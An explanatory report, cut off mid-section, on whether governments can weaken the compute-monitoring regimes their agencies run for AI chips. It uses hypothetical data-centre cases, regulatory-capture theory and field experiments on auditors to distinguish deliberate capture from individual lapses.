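# Can compute-monitoring regimes be weakened by the agencies that operate them?

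## What compute monitoring is and who runs it

Compute monitoring means checking who holds large numbers of AI chips, where the chips are and what their owners run on them. "Compute" is short for computing power, which regulators measure in chips or in the arithmetic operations that chips perform. Governments care about compute because training the most capable AI models takes enormous amounts of it, and because chips, unlike datasets or code, are physical objects that inspectors can count. A monitoring regime consists of the rules, records, inspections and decisions used to do this checking.

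A national agency, such as a trade ministry, an export-control office or an AI regulator, usually operates the compute-monitoring regime. That agency answers to a government that may want more data centres, more chip sales or more powerful AI at home. The agency could weaken its own checks, by mistake or on instruction, and outsiders may struggle to tell which has happened.

### Why AI chips can be monitored

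The usual argument for monitoring compute comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which gives four reasons. Compute is detectable, because large-scale training needs thousands of chips in a building that draws a lot of power. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas data and algorithms spread by copying. It is also quantifiable, and a few firms control the key steps in its supply chain.

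Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that only the Dutch firm ASML builds the lithography machines for the most advanced production. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90%. A regulator with access to a handful of factories could, in principle, record every new chip as it leaves the production line.

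Chips already sold are harder to follow. The research group Epoch AI, whose data Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers buildings that hold only 15% of the total.

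Electricity use and cooling equipment help to identify data centres above a certain size. About 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia data-centre chips commonly used as a yardstick, draw 10 megawatts (MW) and need cooling equipment that stands out on a satellite image. One researcher's image classifier detected every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every one below. At 1,000 chips the cooling units look like those on a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The difficulty of spotting smaller sites makes it harder to catch cheats and to check the agency itself. Outsiders can use satellite images to check its claims about very large sites, but for smaller ones they depend heavily on the agency's own records.

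Governments treat AI chips as dual-use goods, with both civilian and military applications. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for chip inspections, notes that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and that the two differ at most in code and data. It compares chips with the centrifuges that enrich uranium, which can make reactor fuel or, in another configuration and with more time, bomb material. A count of chips therefore does not show whether their owner is breaking a rule. Someone has to judge that from customers, logs or code, and a superior can more easily pressure them to change a judgement than a count.

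### Thresholds

No agency can examine every computer, so regimes set a compute threshold, an amount above which duties begin. Some thresholds apply to the total number of operations in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Others apply to the capacity of a group of chips. US export rules express capacity as total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. For an H100, TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824.

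The two kinds of threshold connect through time:

total operations = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running

At full rated speed, 4,000 H100s pass 10^25 operations in about 29 days. At 40% of that speed, which allows for ordinary inefficiency, they need about 73 days.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) collected the figures that lawmakers had used for training runs. The largest capacity threshold now in force comes from the US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips, described in *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026). The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is at the strict end of the range. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute,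 a US research group, published it as a proposal.

| Instrument | Threshold | Status in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP per model: extra duties for "systemic risk" | Law | Scholefield and colleagues |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 FLOP per model: reporting | Revoked | Scholefield and colleagues |
| California Senate Bill 1047 | 10^26 FLOP per model | Vetoed | Scholefield and colleagues |
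| US remote access rule | 12,000,000 TPP provided to companies from restricted countries, or about 758 H100s | In force | National Law Review |
| Draft treaty on superintelligence | 10^22 FLOP: approval and monitoring; 10^24 FLOP: ban; more than 16 H100s: registration | Proposal | Scher and colleagues |

Thresholds need revising as better algorithms get more out of each chip. Scholefield and colleagues point out that the EU act gave this task to the EU AI Office, the US order to the Secretary of Commerce, and the California bill to the state's Government Operations Agency, all of them executive bodies. An official who raises a threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 removes every training run between the two from monitoring without falsifying any records. There may also be good technical reasons for the change, which makes the official's motive hard for outsiders to judge.

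### One data centre, from declaration to penalty

A hypothetical data centre in an invented country has 4,000 H100s and draws roughly 4 MW. The country's law requires operators to register their chips, name their large customers and report training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Each requirement resembles something that a government or a researcher has proposed or enacted. In this scenario, the operator has secretly moved 600 of the registered chips to a buyer who should not have them.

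Monitoring begins when the operator's compliance officer fills in a declaration form, which a registry official at the agency accepts or sends back with questions. Whoever designed the form has more discretion than either of them, because later officials can check only the information it requires. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial number of every chip in a covered cluster, updated at least every 90 days. Malaysia's planned disclosure duty is narrower. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), it will cover only chips subject to US export controls (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the main type of AI chip). The responsible ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China.

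The next step is physical inspection, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the available methods, rates as deployable today but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous coverage. Someone therefore has to choose which sites to visit, how much notice to give, and which chips to check. The choice of chips alone can determine whether the inspector discovers that any are missing. If the inspector asks to see 20 chips drawn at random from the register, the chance that at least one is among the missing 600 is 1 − 0.85^20, or about 96%. If the operator picks the 20, the chance can be zero. Either way, the visit takes an afternoon and the inspector reports having verified a sample of 20.

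Analysts then compare the register with other evidence, such as import records, customer lists and electricity bills. The 600 missing chips should show up as a shortfall of around 0.6 MW in power use. But idle chips draw less power than busy ones, so an analyst who prefers an innocent explanation can attribute the shortfall to idle chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* likewise argued that electricity figures could mislead under the Malaysian plan without physical audits, because chips vary in their real power draw.

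If the analysts still think something is wrong, a senior official must make a finding. The official decides how much proof is enough, whether to record the case as a "violation", a "discrepancy" or "unresolved", and how to interpret the law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives an example of how much can depend on that interpretation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its regulations. The rule of November 2026 brings much of this renting under them.

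The head of the agency, a minister or a committee of several departments normally decides what to do with a finding. They may weigh jobs, investment and diplomacy, which an inspector may not. They may also decide not to investigate, which leaves no finding to act on. Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported on 12 November that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, a local company accused of helping to channel Nvidia chips to Chinese users. Later that month he told a newspaper that verification was under way with the relevant agencies, as The Straits Times reported. These statements don't establish whether the allegations are true, but they show that a minister, and not only an inspector, speaks for the state on whether to investigate.

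In the last step, a court, a licensing office or a minister imposes a penalty, such as a fine, the loss of a licence or an end to chip supplies. The amount, the settlement terms and the length of any appeal are all discretionary. Technical studies often stop before this step. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, say that they treat detection as the end of their analysis. But if the agency detects a violation and then settles for a small sum, the operator can treat the payment as a cost of doing business.

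If each of the six links passes on a real violation 90% of the time, and the links fail independently, only about 53% of violations lead to a penalty (0.9^6). Many cases can therefore slip through without anyone intending it, and someone who wants to protect the operator needs to block only one link.

### How a government controls an agency

A government can weaken a compute-monitoring regime in several ways, few of which require ordering the agency to ignore a violation. It appoints the head of the agency and can often dismiss them, and the head knows this. It sets the budget and staffing, so it can halve the number of inspections by cutting travel money, without changing the rules. It controls access to sites through domestic inspectors' legal powers of entry and foreign inspectors' visas or permissions. It may reserve the right to approve cases before the agency opens or refers them. It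 can also keep the results unpublished, so parliament, the press and other states cannot check them.

In an international body, member states hold these powers. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets them out explicitly. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would appoint the technical body's Director-General for four years, renewable once, and could recall him or her. It would also adopt the budget and approve challenge inspections, which are visits to sites that another party suspects. Each council member could veto the technical body's decisions, and proactive council decisions would need consensus. On a plain reading, either country could stop the council from approving a challenge inspection of its own data centres. As a counterweight, both countries would keep their own intelligence efforts, and inspectors from both would have to approve in writing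 any training run above the monitoring threshold.

At the national level, the Bureau of Industry and Security was unusually frank about who wrote its new rule. Its November 2026 press notice, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale read the phrase as a sign that departments were split over whether to issue the rule at all. In this case, outside direction tightened the agency's controls, but it could also be used to loosen them.

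Governments also have legitimate uses for every one of these levers. Elected ministers ought to set budgets and be able to remove incompetent officials, so the use of a lever is by itself weak evidence of misuse. Common control, where one superior can disable several checks together, deserves more attention. If the same minister appoints the chief inspector, approves the cases and decides what the agency publishes, then three apparent safeguards amount to one.

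### Three arrangements

In the most familiar arrangement, a state monitors its own firms under domestic law. In 2026 this monitoring is limited. The EU act attaches duties to models above its threshold, but much of the information comes from the developers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found self-reporting requirements in the EU, the United States and China, and cautioned that they do not replace external oversight. Systematic counting of chips in data centres is less advanced. Malaysia is one of the countries that has moved towards it and, according to The Straits Times, expects to put its data centre bill before Parliament in 2027, subject to government approval. Regulators in this arrangement have a common conflict of interest, because they oversee an industry that their own government wants to grow.

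A state can also monitor its exports abroad. This is the most developed arrangement, and the United States runs the leading example. The US remote access rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and added licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also requires a licence if a supplier knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another restricted country. The imagined 4,000-chip data centre has more than five times that capacity. Splitting the work between buildings would not avoid the requirement, because the rule counts linked sites together, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

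Private firms do much of the early work under this rule. According to National Law Review, the supplier must obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers, and if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve that red flag before shipping. But a Malaysian analyst told The Straits Times that companies that rent out space and power for other people's servers may know little about who ultimately uses the computing capacity.

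The exporting state's officials can question a seller at home, but they need the host government's cooperation to carry out an end-use check, a visit to confirm that an exported item is where the buyer said it would be. That government may have sought the data centre as an investment. *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), citing Malaysia's national news agency Bernama, reports Johari as saying that US authorities wanting confirmation about chips in Malaysia "can always check with the government". If that were the only check, the exporting state would be relying on the host's word.

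The third arrangement is a treaty under which a national agency reports on its own country. For AI compute, such treaties have only been proposed. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each state would locate and register its own covered chips within 120 days, and foreign inspectors would then check the result. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend would rely on an international network of AI safety institutes with authority to pause dangerous projects. Most existing institutes are national bodies, so their ties to their governments would carry over into the network. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a less demanding model in which developers notify their host government, or an international body, before a large training run, and the company that supplies the compute confirms the notice before granting access.

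Such a treaty would also be technically hard to verify. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot at present verify each other's compliance with rules on data centre computations, but might be able to after five years of serious effort. They distinguish unilateral methods, such as satellite images and espionage, from cooperative ones, in which the state being checked helps to prove its own compliance. Unilateral methods reveal the rough scale of another country's chips and power supply but little about what the chips compute. To learn more, other countries need help from the state whose compliance is in question. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks, some built into chips, some placed around them and some dependent on personnel.

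Researchers have studied the hardware more than the question of who would keep a national agency honest in this position. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their work does not cover how the United States and China would each verify that the other's domestic enforcement is genuine, or who would operate the control regime. The problem is more serious under a treaty than in domestic regulation or export control, because the regulated party may be the state itself, which also pays the agency that compiles its register.

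### Capture and lapse

Systematic capture is the lasting, directed weakening of an agency's work in favour of the party it monitors, which may be a firm or the state itself. An individual lapse is a failure by particular staff through error, overload or private corruption. The institution did not direct the lapse and would correct it.

The inspection of the imagined data centre could fail through a lapse or through capture. In a lapse, an inspector with five more sites to visit that week lets the operator choose which 20 chips to show her, and she misses the 600 that have gone. Her supervisor later notices that the sample was not random and sends a second team. Under capture, the ministry wants the country's largest cloud company left alone, so it has issued a procedure that always lets operators choose the sample. The inspector follows the procedure correctly and misses the same 600 chips.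 When a colleague asks for a random sample, the ministry refuses.

In both cases, the visit produces the same report, which confirms 4,000 chips in a building that holds 3,400. The cases differ in who wrote the procedure and in what the agency does once somebody points out the gap.

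## What theory says about captured agencies and individual lapses

An inspector who notices that 600 chips are missing from a data centre can report the gap or keep quiet. Economists have a standard way of analysing that choice, which helps explain when an inspector will be honest and why honesty is much harder to secure when her own government wants the finding hidden.

### The inspector's choice

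*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes an organisation with three levels. A principal at the top wants something done, an agent at the bottom does it, and a supervisor in the middle watches the agent because the principal cannot. ("Agent" here means the party being watched, such as a data centre operator, not an agency.) In Tirole's main example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. An engineer checks a sample and reports to the owner, who sees only that the pieces have arrived. The engineer can always understate the number of faults.

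If the owner can see every payment among the three of them, he can get honest reports at little cost. He pays the engineer the same wage whatever she reports, so she has no reason to lie. This can fail when the worker and the engineer exchange payments or favours that the owner cannot observe, which Tirole calls hidden transfers. If the owner docks the worker's pay for faulty pieces, for example, the worker gains from the engineer's silence and can share the gain with her. In the simplest version of the model, the engineer's reports become worthless and the owner would do better not to hire her.

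Tirole presents that result as an extreme case. If the owner can observe something else that correlates with true quality, he can tie the engineer's pay to it and give her a reason to be strict. Tirole also expects most hidden transfers to be non-monetary. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in two French public bodies usually sided with their workers, and that supervisors sometimes falsified information because it seemed sensible or even in the general interest.

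For a chip inspector, the choice comes down to a comparison. She hides the finding when

gain from hiding > reward for reporting + (chance of punishment × size of penalty)

Suppose an operator hints to an agency official that hiding a finding would get her a consulting job worth $50,000. An honest report would help her towards a promotion worth $10,000. If she hides the finding, there is a 20% chance that her agency discovers this and ends her career, which would cost her $400,000. The expected cost of hiding it is $10,000 + 0.2 × $400,000 = $90,000, which is more than the job is worth, so she reports. But an operator with millions at stake can offer more than $90,000. The agency therefore has to keep the expected cost above the most that the operator would pay.

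Besides hiding a finding, a supervisor can help an operator by agreeing in advance not to monitor it. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, consider both kinds of collusion and find that the principal can ignore the advance agreement if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. By that reasoning, an agreement not to monitor is a smaller worry for a simple chip count than for an expensive investigation of what the chips computed. Such an agreement is also harder to prove afterwards than a hidden finding, because there is no suppressed report to find.

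### When the government wants the finding hidden

Under a treaty on AI compute, the other member states would be the principal, the national agency would be the supervisor, and the monitored party would be the agency's own state or a laboratory that the state wants to protect. That state also pays and promotes the agency's inspectors and decides whether to prosecute them.

The ministry then has no need to bribe the inspector, because it can give her a promotion worth $10,000 for keeping quiet. If she reports, it moves her to a dead-end post or charges her with revealing secrets, so instead of earning a reward she loses, say, $100,000. The chance of punishment for silence falls from 20% to perhaps 1%, because the people who would investigate her work for the same government. The right-hand side is now −$100,000 + 0.01 × $400,000 = −$96,000, so she would stay silent even if the promotion were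 worth nothing.

Reporting would be worthwhile again only if the chance of punishment exceeded 27.5%, since 0.275 × $400,000 equals the $110,000 she would give up by reporting. Other states normally can't impose that penalty because they can't dismiss or try her. But they can leave her government worse off for concealing a violation by finding it themselves and responding to it. This is close to Tirole's remedy of using another observable sign of the truth. For compute, such outside evidence exists mainly for very large sites.

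The ministry's favours also differ from Tirole's hidden transfers in that they are ordinary administrative decisions, such as a promotion, a budget increase or a transfer to another office. An auditor who checked the inspector's bank account would find only her salary. A consulting job from an operator, by contrast, might break a conflict-of-interest rule.

The arithmetic leaves out many factors. Governments are usually divided, and a rival ministry, a court or the next government may want the finding made public. Some officials report even when they suffer greatly for it, while others stay silent without any reward because they believe their country needs the chips. Finding out how strongly real inspectors respond to pay and penalties requires evidence, including field experiments on auditors.

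### How a whole agency comes to serve those it regulates

Tirole's model explains why one supervisor might hide one finding. The best-known account of why entire regulatory systems favour the regulated is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A government can favour an industry by paying it subsidies, keeping out new competitors, holding back substitute products and fixing prices. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. The public bears the cost of such favours but can't vote on each one, so it leaves the decisions to representatives with wide discretion.

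Stigler tested the idea on US states' truck weight limits in the early 1930s. Railways wanted strict limits because trucks were taking their short-distance freight. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where railways mostly carried long-distance freight and so had less to fear, and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The result fits his theory but doesn't show that railways caused any particular limit. A state that cared only about its road surfaces would also allow heavier trucks on better roads.

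Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers now closely associate it with the idea. Even an admiring essay in ProMarket, the online magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, concedes that Stigler's most famous sentence claims too much.

Stigler's theory also relies mainly on the industry wanting regulation. A large cloud company might welcome registration duties that its smaller rivals could not afford. But the main worry about compute monitoring is that a company or a state will want the rules to exist and the checks to find nothing.

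*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) comes closer to that worry because it treats the agency as a separate player with its own information. In this kind of model, a legislature relies on an agency to learn a firm's true costs. A firm with lower costs than the legislature supposes makes extra profit, and it will reward the agency for hiding this. In Laffont and Tirole's account, an interest group has more power when it wants inefficient regulation, meaning regulation that leaves the legislature knowing less, so the group that would pay most does not always capture the regulator. One explanation is that an agency can always withhold evidence but can't report evidence it never found. This gives an advantage to anyone who wants a compute-monitoring agency to stay quiet.

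The remedy in their model is to reduce what interest groups stand to gain or lose from the agency's decisions. In price regulation, this means letting the firm keep less of the money it saves, so that it has less profit to protect. For compute, the remedy suggests some caution about very large penalties. An operator that would lose its entire chip supply over one adverse finding will go to great lengths to prevent that finding. Graduated penalties would weaken that motive, but they would also weaken deterrence. The remedy is less useful against a state, because outsiders have little influence over how much it values undeclared computing power.

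### What a charge of capture has to show

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too readily. They define capture as regulation that is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's interests, by the intent and action of the industry. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore set out what the public interest requires, in terms that others can dispute and possibly refute. The accuser should then show that policy shifted away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry deliberately acted to cause this shift and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

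The requirement of intent rules out many familiar arguments for capture. An industry may benefit from an agency's decisions through coincidence, mistakes or bureaucratic drift, or because a policy that serves the public also suits the industry. A motive proves little, since nearly every regulated firm has one. Carpenter and Moss cite an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney predicted that the commission supervising the railways would increasingly adopt the railways' point of view. The letter records only what one interested observer expected, though scholars have often quoted it as proof of capture.

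Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the case closest to full proof, but they think even it falls short, because evidence that the airlines' own actions caused the shift remains elusive. They accept that such a high standard may cause them to miss real cases. The standard is even harder to meet in compute monitoring, since a minister can give an instruction orally or classify it. It seems sensible to let the standard of proof depend on the consequences of a finding. An accusation against a named minister should meet all three requirements, but a request for a second inspection can rest on much less evidence, because it does little harm to an innocent agency.

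They call capture "weak" when special interests reduce the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than it would be with none. Capture is "strong" when the public would do better to scrap the regulation or replace both it and the agency. Evidence that a chip registry favours one company is therefore not in itself a reason to abolish the registry. They call capture "corrosive" when organised firms make rules or enforcement weaker than the law intended or the public interest requires. This describes the danger to a compute-monitoring regime better than Stigler's account of industries that use regulation to shut out competitors.

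### Capture by industry and control by the state

Carpenter and Moss write mainly about capture by industries, though they allow that other interests, such as labour unions, can capture a regulator. A state that weakens the monitoring of its own compute poses a different problem, because a government can lawfully direct its agencies and plausibly claim to speak for the public.

Within one country, legislation is a partial guide to the public interest. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket looking for that interest in statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. If a statute requires an agency to inspect data centres and a minister privately tells it to leave one company alone, the minister has departed from that standard. If parliament openly repeals the duty, the result may be bad policy, but capture is a less likely explanation. Carpenter and Moss similarly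 consider deregulation less likely to count as capture when voters have approved it through elections than when it starts inside an agency.

A treaty changes this, because the other member states had no vote in the election and accepted limits on their own AI projects in return for honest monitoring. They would judge the public interest by the text of the treaty. A government could have its voters' full support for lenient monitoring of a national laboratory and still be breaking its promise to the other members.

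Industry capture and state control also call for different evidence and remedies. For industry capture, investigators look for lobbying, job offers and threats of legal action, all of which a government that wants an honest agency can restrict. For state control, they look at instructions, appointments and budgets, but the government that would have to impose the remedy is the source of the problem. In practice the two can overlap. A cloud company may persuade a trade minister that it is vital to the economy, and the minister may then instruct the agency. An investigator who looked only for contacts between the company and the agency would miss the company's influence.

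### Several checks under one superior

Governments often respond to doubts about a monitoring regime by adding another check. How much this helps depends on who controls it.

Suppose a registry, an inspection team and an analysis unit each look for the same violation, and each misses it 20% of the time. Only one of them has to succeed for the violation to be caught, unlike in a process that runs from declaration to penalty, where every step has to work. If the three fail independently, all three miss the violation only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time.

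Now suppose all three answer to one superior, who has a 10% chance of silencing them all on any given violation. The share of violations that get through rises to 10.7%.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Violations that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Three checks with independent lapses | 0.2³ | 0.8% |
| The same three, with a 10% chance that one superior silences all | 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.2³ | 10.7% |
| A fourth check under the same superior | 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.2⁴ | 10.1% |
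| An outside check that misses half, in place of the fourth | 0.50 × 10.7% | 5.4% |

The fourth internal check barely helps, even though it is as good as the others, because the superior can silence it too. However many such checks the government adds, at least 10% of violations will get through. The outside check is much less reliable than the internal ones, missing half of all violations, but it halves the share that gets through because it keeps working when the superior intervenes. Better training for the internal staff would help as little as the fourth check. If each of the three internal checks missed only 10% of violations, 10.1% would still get through.

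The 10% chance of silencing is an invented figure, but the conclusion would hold with a lower one. A 1% chance would still more than double the share of violations that get through, from 0.8% to 1.8%. The independence of the outside check matters more. If the same government could also block the outside check in half of the cases it silences at home, for example by refusing visas, the last figure in the table would rise from 5.4% to 7.9%.

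### Tests for telling capture from lapses

An outsider usually sees only results, such as missed violations and closed files. Five features of those results can help distinguish capture from individual lapses, and official inquiries into failed monitors have drawn on such evidence. Each feature also has innocent explanations, so none is conclusive on its own.

Honest mistakes should fall in both directions. A careless clerk records too many chips at some sites and too few at others. If each error in a register is equally likely to help or hurt an operator, the chance that ten errors all favour that operator is 1 in 1,024. Some lapses do lean one way, however. Overworked inspectors miss real violations much more often than they report false ones. For missed violations, it is therefore more useful to compare operators, since overwork alone gives no reason for one company to benefit much more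 than others of similar size and complexity.

Correlation between the checks' misses is another clue. When lapses are independent, the inspection team misses 20% of violations, whether or not the registry caught them. In the example with a common superior, the inspection team misses 49% of the violations that the registry missed, and the analysis unit misses 79% of those that both missed. But a skilful smuggler can produce the same pattern by hiding chips so well that every check fails. To separate the two explanations, investigators need to compare cases that were equally hard to detect.

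If the problem lies with one lazy or corrupt inspector, it should disappear when she leaves. An instruction from above outlasts her, because her successor receives it too. A badly drafted procedure or a shortage of travel money also outlasts her, so a problem that persists after staff change points to the institution but does not show that anyone intended it. A change of minister or agency head can be more informative, especially if the number of cases against one company rises or falls soon afterwards while the numbers for other companies stay the same.

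The level at which cases stop can help identify who is responsible. Individual lapses tend to happen early, when an inspector overlooks something and never opens a file. If inspectors keep sending up complete files with recommendations to act, and the same senior official keeps stopping them, the inspectors are probably not the problem. The official may still have a good reason, since part of the job is to reject weak cases. Long-standing capture can also occur without this pattern, because staff learn which files are a waste of time and stop preparing them.

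An agency's reaction to exposure is often the best evidence of whether it is captured or simply made a mistake. An agency that made a mistake can reopen the case, look for similar ones and change the procedure, while a captured agency has reasons to refuse a second inspection, restrict access to the records or move the person who raised the alarm. An honest agency may also be defensive for a while out of embarrassment, so outsiders can learn more from what it does over the following months than from its first statement to the press.

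### An invented case of 40 files

Suppose that an agency opens 40 files on one large cloud company, which the government regards as a national champion, and four lead to action, such as a fine or a formal warning. Across all other companies, 40% of files lead to action. At that rate, the expected number for this company would be 16. If each of its files independently had a 40% chance of leading to action, the chance of four or fewer doing so would be about 3 in 100,000.

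Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation, even if somebody searched through many companies for the most suspicious one. Among 200 companies with 40 files each, the chance that at least one would show so low a count is only about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that officials decided each file separately. If 36 of the files came from a single shipment and one legal question settled them all, they are closer to one decision than to 36.

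Ruling out luck leaves several possible causes. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter in his book with Moss, Carpenter warns that few studies have shown that capture explains a correlation between an agency's decisions and an industry's wishes. The agency may instead be responding rationally to other features of the firms.

Weaker files could explain the whole gap. Suppose that strong files lead to action 70% of the time and weak ones 10% of the time, whichever company they concern. If half of the files on other companies are strong and half are weak, 40% of all those files should lead to action. If all 40 files on the cloud company are weak, the expected number of actions is four. A famous company could easily have files this weak if it attracts many anonymous tips, most of them baseless.

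Reviewers could test this explanation by grading the 40 files alongside a sample from other companies, with names removed. If the cloud company's files are just as strong, the explanation fails. If they are weaker, favouritism may still be the reason, because the agency may have sent the company fewer inspectors or asked it for fewer records. Bac and Kucuksenel describe this kind of agreement not to look, and a review of the files alone would miss it. Inspection hours and document requests would be better evidence.

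A lawful change of policy could have the same effect. Suppose the responsible minister announces that the agency will close first-time record-keeping breaches without action and concentrate on missing chips. If 36 of the cloud company's 40 files concern such breaches, and few files on other companies do, a large gap will appear between it and other companies even though officials treat everyone alike. Investigators can check whether the policy came before the decisions, whether the agency published it, and whether other companies with the same kind of breach benefited. They should also ask who proposed it. A minister can write a general rule with one company in mind, and the evidence of that intent will be in the drafting papers and the records of the company's meetings with the ministry, not in the 40 files.

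## Experiments and measurements on monitors who misreport

Theory can predict when an inspector will keep quiet, but to measure how often real inspectors do, researchers need a second reading of the same thing from someone with no stake in the result. They can send another team to test the smoke from the same factory chimney, or dig into a village road to estimate what materials the builders used. Outsiders can seldom make such checks on nuclear material or AI chips, which sit in guarded buildings. Pollution control and public works therefore offer better measurements of dishonest monitoring than either of those fields.

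### Auditors who depend on the plants they audit

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required many of its dirtier factories to submit a yearly pollution audit since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer. The rules barred audit firms from working for the same plant more than three years in a row, and the state's pollution board could disqualify firms that filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, which was probably too little to cover all the required samples and laboratory tests.

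*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the board, that tested whether auditors would report differently if they no longer depended on the plants. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

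Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were close to these "backchecks". Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also backchecked some plants that were still under the old rules, which allowed a comparison between the two systems.

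Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit.

| Particle readings | Auditors' reports | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules: above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Old rules: just below it (75–100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |
| New rules: just below it | 39% | 14% |

Auditors seem to have written down figures just below the limit, which would pass without attracting attention. Readings can also cluster there because plants clean up only as much as the law requires, or because officials set the limit at a level that most plants could already meet. The backchecks rule out both explanations here, because the true readings were widely spread and many were over the limit.

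The new rules cut false passes by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly under the new one. The earlier errors therefore came from the way plants hired and paid auditors, not from a lack of skill or a few dishonest firms that the new system happened to exclude.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the board's penalties. Plants just over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, because the board ordered or threatened closure in fewer than 10% of its actions against plants less than 50% above the limit, compared with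 more than 70% of those against plants at over ten times the limit.

The experiment has several limitations. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but it began at the same time for every plant under the new rules. The estimated fall in pollution also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. About 30% of the plants in the sample filed no audit in a given year. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the effect could fade over a longer period if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

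### Central auditors and village roads

Another option is to leave local arrangements alone and send in auditors from the capital, though the auditors may take a share of the stolen money and keep quiet. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested such audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with public money, typically about $8,800 per village.

The central government's audit agency normally inspected about 4% of these projects. In 283 villages, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain. Olken assigned audits by subdistrict, not by village, because officials who heard of an audit in a neighboring village might have expected one too.

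After the roads were finished, engineers dug core samples to estimate the materials used, asked suppliers about prices and interviewed villagers about wages. Olken subtracted this cost estimate from what each village claimed to have spent. He also had several test roads built to measure the material lost in honest construction, so that he would not count ordinary waste as theft.

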